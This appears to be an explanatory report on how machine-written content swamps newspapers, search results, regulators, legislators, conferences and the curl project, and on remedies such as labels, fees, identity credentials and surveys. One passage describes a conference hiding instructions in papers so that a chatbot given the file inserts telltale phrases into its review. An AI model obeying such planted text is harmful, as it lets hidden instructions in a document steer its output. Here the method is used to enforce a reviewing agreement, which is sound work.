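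Readers who took the AI quiz made about 0.11 more visits a day in the first three days, but by the second week the difference was small enough to be due to chance. All of the measurable increase came from people who already read the paper heavily. After five months, cancellations were about a third lower in the quiz group, which Campante and colleagues estimate would be worth €456,000 a year to the newspaper. A follow-up survey of a different sample of 1,683 people in February 2026 found no lasting effect on worry or trust.

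The experiment is good evidence against the claim that awareness of fakes makes everybody stop trusting everything. But a three-question quiz is much milder than years of encountering fake pages, and 94% of the people who took it already subscribed to a respected newspaper. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about people who have no trusted source to return to. A flood of fake pages could still lead them to use less news of any kind.

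### Labels, search rules and payments

The European Union's AI Act relies on labels, which change the appearance of AI-written material but not its volume or profitability. Article 50 requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a form that software can read. This has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December (Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026)). People who use AI professionally must also visibly label deepfakes and AI-written text on matters of public interest (ERA Portal Austria's *EC publishes first draft of Code of Practice* (2026)). This labelling duty exempts text that a person has reviewed before publication, according to Usercentrics, a company that sells compliance software. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to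 Me?*).

The visible label would miss most content farms. An article about eggs would hardly count as a matter of public interest, so it wouldn't need the label, and someone who runs a fake local newspaper under an invented author's name is unlikely to label its political stories. Honest publishers are more likely to comply, so readers may see the label more often on careful work than on junk. The hidden marks are more promising, because search engines and social platforms could use them to limit how many AI-written pages they show from one owner. But Article 50 doesn't require them to do that, and an operator can probably remove the marks by having an open-weight model reword the text.

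In March 2024, Google announced a rule against "scaled content abuse", which forbids publishing many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings instead of helping users, whether people or software write them. This is a better target than AI writing itself, since a plumber can still use AI to tidy up a website. Graphite's figures don't show whether the rule works. AI-written articles made up 12% of Google's results in May 2024 and 14% in June 2025, but Graphite used a different detector each time. Their share of first-place results is low, which could be because of the rule or because few other sites link to new AI pages.

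Payout rules directly target the financial incentive. In July 2025 YouTube clarified that it does not pay for mass-produced or repetitive videos, and Meta said it would stop paying accounts that repeatedly reuse other people's material. Meta's rule is about copying, so a newly generated picture of a crab Jesus would not obviously break it. YouTube's rule comes closer to the problem because it covers mass-produced material even if it is original. Neither rule affects scammers, who get their money from victims, not the platform.

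Google could do something similar with advertising, since it runs both the search engine and AdSense. To remove the 18 egg-and-lifestyle sites from search results, Google has to judge each one, and the owner can register new addresses for a few dollars. Closing the single AdSense account behind them would cut off their income from that network at once. The account is easier to find than the 13 banks that processed payments for spam, because its identifier appears in each page's code. About 17% of the mostly AI-written sites with AdSense shared an account with another site, so closing accounts this way would reach the largest farms first and leave most single-site owners alone. Google would also lose its share of the advertising revenue, which gives it a reason to act slowly.

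## Agencies, journals and software projects swamped by machine-written submissions

Machine-written submissions can use up the time of people who have to check them, even if the text persuades nobody. A regulator has to consider comments from the public before it makes a rule, a journal editor has to find reviewers for every plausible paper, and programmers who maintain widely used software have to check each reported security hole in case it is real. They can't ignore a submission the way Google can drop a content farm from its search results or a reader can close a page.

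### Fake comments before language models

In 2017 the US telecommunications regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, proposed to repeal the net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies for faster delivery. The commission received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel 2021, *New York Attorney General*).

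Broadband for America, an industry group, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million fake comments supporting the repeal of net neutrality rules. A 19-year-old student used automated software to submit 7.7 million against repeal, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). Another 1.6 million fake comments supporting the rules came from a source that investigators could not identify. The industry group paid about 49 cents per comment, close to Musser's estimate for a human-written post, while the student's comments cost almost nothing to send.

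The industry paid marketing firms to collect people's consent, often by offering rewards such as gift cards, but the firms made up the consent. One advertising company claimed to have signed up 1.5 million people but had copied about 1.4 million of the names from a data breach, according to BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"*. Law & Crime describes a comment submitted in the name of a man who had died seven years earlier.

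The campaign aimed to create a false appearance of public consensus. According to internal documents, apparent public support would give the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover" for repeal. The FCC did repeal the rules, but the number of fake comments alone cannot explain why, since 9.3 million favored keeping the rules and 8.5 million favored repeal.

A law review article, *Fraudulent malattributed comments in agency rulemaking*, calls the alarm over such comments "over-wrought" and says it misunderstands what these consultations are for. An agency should weigh the reasons people give, and a million copies of one reason add nothing to it. That is a good answer for the FCC, but the campaign also sent half a million fake letters to Congress, whose members care how many voters hold a view. The flood also made the FCC's roughly four million genuine comments harder to find,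 since fakes outnumbered them by more than four to one.

Three of the marketing firms paid $4.4 million in settlements over 5.4 million comments, or about 81 cents per comment. The industry group had paid less than that for each comment, so penalties of this size could make the business unprofitable if firms expected to be caught. The broadband companies paid no penalties because investigators found no evidence that they knew about the fraud.

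Farrell and Schneier, in *Grassroots' Bot Campaigns are Coming*, argue that investigators detected the fake comments because they were crude, and that AI can now produce convincing ones in large numbers. Varied wording would remove one clue, but real people could still say that they never wrote the comments submitted under their names.

### 20,000 emails to an air regulator

In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for about 17 million people in Southern California, voted on fees to discourage gas furnaces and water heaters. Proposals there usually attract a handful of comments at most, but this one drew more than 20,000 emails in opposition. The board rejected it 7 to 5. Public records showed that the emails came through CiviClick, a company that sells an "AI-powered" advocacy service, according to GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed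 California Air Decision*.

That headline overstates what is known. How the campaign used AI is unclear, and the agency itself did not firmly conclude that a machine wrote the emails, according to Planning Magazine. Staff contacted about 175 of the supposed senders and got five replies, three of them from people who said they had not written. Even if those five people were typical, the true share of supposed senders who would disown their emails could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

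The effect on the vote is also uncertain. Agency insiders thought the emails almost certainly influenced the board, and one changed vote would have produced a tie. But the consultant behind the campaign pointed out that almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge the rules in court. In 2026 the agency was considering a system to verify that a human had sent each comment, and environmental and health advocates were pressing officials to investigate, according to Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules*.

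### Letters to state legislators

In 2020, Cornell political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether state legislators reply to machine-written letters as often as to human-written ones. They wrote advocacy letters on six policy issues, used GPT-3 to produce hundreds more, and sent about 35,000 emails to roughly 7,200 legislators, choosing at random who got which kind. They found no detectable difference in reply rates on three issues. On the other three, legislators answered the machine-written letters less often, but only by about two percentage points (*How AI Threatens Democracy*, 2023).

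Similar reply rates mean that the offices filtered out very little. Suppose an office answers 18% of human letters and 16% of machine-written ones. If half of its mail is machine-written, 47% of the letters it answers will be too. An official who judges local opinion by the mail would therefore be counting whatever the most prolific sender chose to produce.

A reply doesn't prove that a letter changed a legislator's mind, or even that anyone counted it. Staff in 2020 also had little reason to suspect that a machine had written a letter, and they may be warier now. But letters were informative because they took effort to write, and wariness can't restore that. Someone who spent an evening on a letter probably cared about the issue. When a letter takes seconds to produce, 500 of them may come from 500 worried constituents or from one person with a list of names.

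Effort was never a fair measure, though, because it discouraged people who struggle to write in the official's language. A tenant with a real grievance and poor English can now send a clear letter with a chatbot's help, but an office that discards everything that sounds like a chatbot would lose that letter along with the fakes.

### The curl project and its bug bounty

The best counts of a flood of submissions come from curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg, its founder and a lead developer, says it has perhaps 30 billion installations, including in phones, cars and televisions. From April 2019 the project ran a bug bounty, paying people who reported genuine security flaws. Confirmed flaws earned an average of $1,220 (Stenberg, 2024, *curl bug-bounty stats*).

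| Period | Reports received | Share confirmed as security flaws |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to October 2024 | About 6 a month | 15% |
| First half of 2025 | About 2 a week | About 5% |
| April 2026 | About twice the 2025 rate | 15% to 16% |
| Anthropic's scan, November 2026 | 45 in one email | 11% |

The bounty made bad reports worth sending because, as with spam, even a small chance of payment outweighed the cost of sending one. A person with a one-in-a-hundred chance of earning the average award could expect $12 from a report that a language model wrote for a few cents. *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) reports that about a fifth of submissions were AI slop by mid-2025. One described a crash that had never happened, in a function that did not exist.

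The project first tried less drastic remedies. It asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports, according to LWN, a news site about free software. Banned users could open new accounts the next day. Publicly shaming them helped somewhat. The project ended the bounty on 31 January 2026, after paying more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws. It also stopped taking reports through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programs, and began taking them through the code-hosting site GitHub.

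Reports fell sharply in February. On 1 March the project returned to HackerOne because GitHub's tools were inadequate, but it still paid no rewards. Even without rewards, it then received more reports than before, and this time most of them were good. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the same change at dozens of other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel.

Ending the bounty therefore explains little of the improvement. Better AI models are a likelier cause, since projects that hadn't changed their rewards saw the improvement too. Money does not fully explain the original flood either, because Ruby, Node and Rails also paid for reports through HackerOne, and their numbers stayed flat or fell slightly while curl's rose.

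By May 2026 the curl project was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. It accepted none in July so that the maintainers could rest, a closure Stenberg (2026) announced in *curl summer of bliss*. In October it received about ten reports a day for several days, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 24 October 2026.

The curl project then chose to receive more reports by joining a service in which Anthropic scans important free software for flaws. On 5 November it received 45 supposed vulnerabilities in a single email. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), the maintainers judged that five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs. The remaining report recommended a change that would have created the flaw it described. Two weeks later, 11 of the 41 real problems were still unfixed.

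Maintainers cannot ignore such reports. If curl refuses to list a genuine flaw in the public catalog of vulnerabilities, someone else can list it on appeal (Stenberg, 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*). Some maintainers also have contracts to supply customers with secure releases, and a real hole endangers users no matter who found it (Stenberg, 2026, *ignore the slop*).

These reports flood the project with mostly accurate text. Many of the flaws involve combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use, and no flaw confirmed between October 2023 and May 2026 was rated above medium severity. The maintainers still have to read every report, because one describing a serious flaw could arrive in the same format. The project signed up for the scan because Anthropic reported a high-severity flaw in the autumn of 2026.

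### When the queue stops clearing

A team keeps up as long as the work that arrives each week takes no more hours than its members have. If a share *g* of submissions is genuine, a false one takes *F* hours to dismiss, a genuine one takes *G* hours to deal with and the team has *H* hours a week, the largest number it can clear is

*n* = *H* / ((1 − *g*)*F* + *gG*).

Stenberg's 2025 figures allow a rough estimate of *F*. Each report took three or four people between 30 minutes and three hours each, so 3.5 person-hours is a moderate guess. A genuine flaw also needs a fix and a published explanation, assumed here to take another ten hours. Stenberg works full-time on curl, while the other six members of the security team might have three hours a week each. If Stenberg spends 20 hours a week on reports, the team has 38 hours a week in total.

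If 5% of reports are genuine, as in 2025, the average report takes 3.8 hours and the team can clear about ten a week. At the 2026 rate of 15%, the average is 4.5 hours and the team can clear between eight and nine, because real problems take longer to handle than invented ones. But the team also wastes less time, spending about 20 hours on false reports for each flaw it finds, compared with about 66 at the 5% rate.

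One report a day would take up 31 of the team's 38 weekly hours, leaving almost no slack for a bad week. Ten a day would take 313 hours a week, and after two weeks the team would have a backlog of about 120 reports, which would take 14 weeks to clear even if no more arrived. The team could probably handle fewer reports than this suggests, because the calculation treats ordinary bugs as quick to dismiss, but about 43% of the reports earlier in 2026 were ordinary bugs that still needed fixing.

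Delay is the main harm to honest reporters. Nobody can tell which reports are serious without reading them, so a report of a dangerous flaw waits behind the trivial ones that arrived before it. In the meantime, attackers may find the flaw with the same tools.

### Papers and the reviews of papers

Academic publishing depends on unpaid reviewers, and AI has increased the number of papers while making it tempting for reviewers to stop reading them. In *Explosion of formulaic research articles*, Suchak and colleagues (2025) searched for papers that used a public American health survey to link a single factor to a single disease. They found an average of four a year from 2014 to 2021 and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024. They suspected AI-assisted writing and paper mills (businesses that sell authorship of papers), but it is impossible to tell from counts alone how a particular article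 was written.

The International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the largest AI conferences, received about 7,300 papers for its 2024 meeting and about 19,500 for 2026. Pangram, which makes software to detect AI-written text, judged only 1% of the 2026 papers to be entirely AI-written, so such papers do not explain the increase. The field was already growing quickly, and AI help with drafting may also have contributed.

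Pangram's result for the reviews was much worse, with 21% classified as entirely AI-written. If those reviews were distributed at random and each paper had four, about three papers in five would have received at least one. An earlier study by Weixin Liang and colleagues, *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024), estimated that AI had substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text at four AI conferences soon after ChatGPT's release. It found more AI text in reviews submitted close to the deadline, which suggests that overload was part of the cause.

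In 2026 another leading conference, the International Conference on Machine Learning, hid instructions in papers to catch reviewers who used AI after agreeing not to. The instructions would make a chatbot include certain phrases in its review. The conference rejected about 500 papers whose authors had broken the agreement as reviewers. A person is unlikely to write those phrases by chance, so the method avoids most false accusations. But it catches only reviewers who give a chatbot the whole file, and now that reviewers know about the method, they can look for the hidden text.

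### Fees, deposits and limits on each sender

A fee would be easier to introduce here than for email, but Stenberg has rejected one for curl. International payments and disputed charges would create more work, and some people with real findings would not pay.

A refundable deposit is gentler, but the refund rule matters a great deal. Curl no longer pays rewards, so an honest reporter would risk the deposit and earn nothing. If the project returned a $20 deposit only for confirmed vulnerabilities, a reporter with the typical 15% chance of confirmation would lose $17 on average. If it also returned the deposit for ordinary bugs, the average loss would be about $8. The project should probably keep the money only when the report is invented.

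Even a small fee for public comments would burden genuine commenters and might not deter large companies. A $1 fee in 2017 would have cost the student $7.7 million, which would surely have stopped those comments. It would have raised the industry's bill from $4.2 million to $12.7 million, which large companies might have paid. The roughly four million genuine commenters would have paid about $4 million in total to address their own government.

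Academic conferences have found a fairer way to charge for submissions. The 2026 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence charged $100 per paper but waived the fee when none of the authors had submitted another one, so the fee fell on those who took the most reviewing time.

Limits on volume work the same way without requiring money. In October 2026 curl reduced the number of proposed code changes a contributor may have open at once to two, whether or not they use AI. Productive, honest contributors have to wait a little. Such limits fail where one person can open many accounts, which people banned from curl did easily.

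### Identity checks and personhood credentials

An agency could email each named commenter and count only those who click to confirm. This takes an honest person a few seconds and would have caught many of the names taken from the data breach, provided the fraudsters had entered those people's real addresses. Full identity checks are harder to evade, but they would shut out people who are afraid to give their names or lack the right documents.

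Personhood credentials are meant to avoid this choice. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, describe them as digital certificates that prove the holder is human and reveal nothing else. An issuer, such as a state that already gives people tax numbers, grants each person at most one. When the holder signs up to a website, the credential produces a pseudonym that works only there. The website can recognize a returning holder, but neither it nor the issuer can link that person's activity across sites, even if they cooperate.

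Limiting the consultation to one comment per credential would have cut the student's contribution from 7.7 million comments to one. The industry's campaign could have adapted by paying people to lend their credentials. At $10 a person, $4.2 million would have bought 420,000 comments, which is 95% fewer than the campaign got but still enough to look like a popular movement.

Credentials proving that a sender is a real person would not have helped curl much in 2026. The reports came from real people using AI, or from a company that the project had invited, and a project can still receive a large number of accurate reports when many people each send one. Such credentials also don't show whether the sender wrote the text or believes it.

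Adler and colleagues acknowledge further risks, including that some people could be unable to get a credential and that issuers could have too much power over who takes part online. Their design also assumes that AI cannot forge advanced cryptography. That assumption has needed more care since December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now protecting the internet. A credential system would need cryptography that its issuers can replace.

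### AI triage, shared work and opinion surveys

AI can also sort incoming material before people see it. Suppose a screening program removes 90% of false reports and wrongly removes 5% of genuine ones. If curl received 20 reports a week with 5% genuine, screening would reduce the work from about 77 hours to 16, which the team could handle. At 70 reports a week with 15% genuine, the work would fall from 313 hours to about 121, still three times the hours the team has. The program would also discard a report of a real flaw about every two weeks.

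Screening therefore works well against junk but poorly against a flood of accurate reports. It would also require telling vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs, which Stenberg finds AI models still do poorly. AI is more useful earlier in the process. The project runs AI tools on its own code, and flaws they find before release don't lead to reports.

Screening submissions for AI authorship would be worse than screening them for errors. It would have rejected every recent report to curl, since Stenberg says that all of them involved AI to some extent. It would also hurt people who write in a second language. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven early detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English exam. On average, the detectors wrongly labeled 61% of the essays as machine-written. Newer detectors make fewer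 such mistakes, but screening for AI would still reject a real complaint that someone had used AI to help express.

Since 26 October 2026, curl has handled reports of low- and medium-severity flaws in public so that outsiders can help assess and fix them. This doesn't reduce the work per report, and it gives attackers longer to exploit a flaw before users have the fix. The project accepts these drawbacks but keeps serious flaws private.

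Unlike curl, agencies can get much of what they want from submissions by surveying the public, because much of what they want is a measure of opinion. A random sample of 1,000 residents would show the share of Southern Californians who opposed the appliance fees to within about three percentage points, however many emails CiviClick sent. The agency would have to draw the sample from addresses rather than from an online panel, where bots can answer too. A survey adds no burden for people who write letters, and it also reaches people who would never write one.

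Letters would still matter for their facts and arguments, and using AI to sort them for this purpose does little harm to honest writers. A program can group emails that make the same point, so staff read each argument once and then look for unusual letters, such as one from a plumber who knows that the new heaters won't fit in older apartments. The plumber doesn't have to prove their identity for the letter to count, and 20,000 copies of another argument add almost nothing to the reading.
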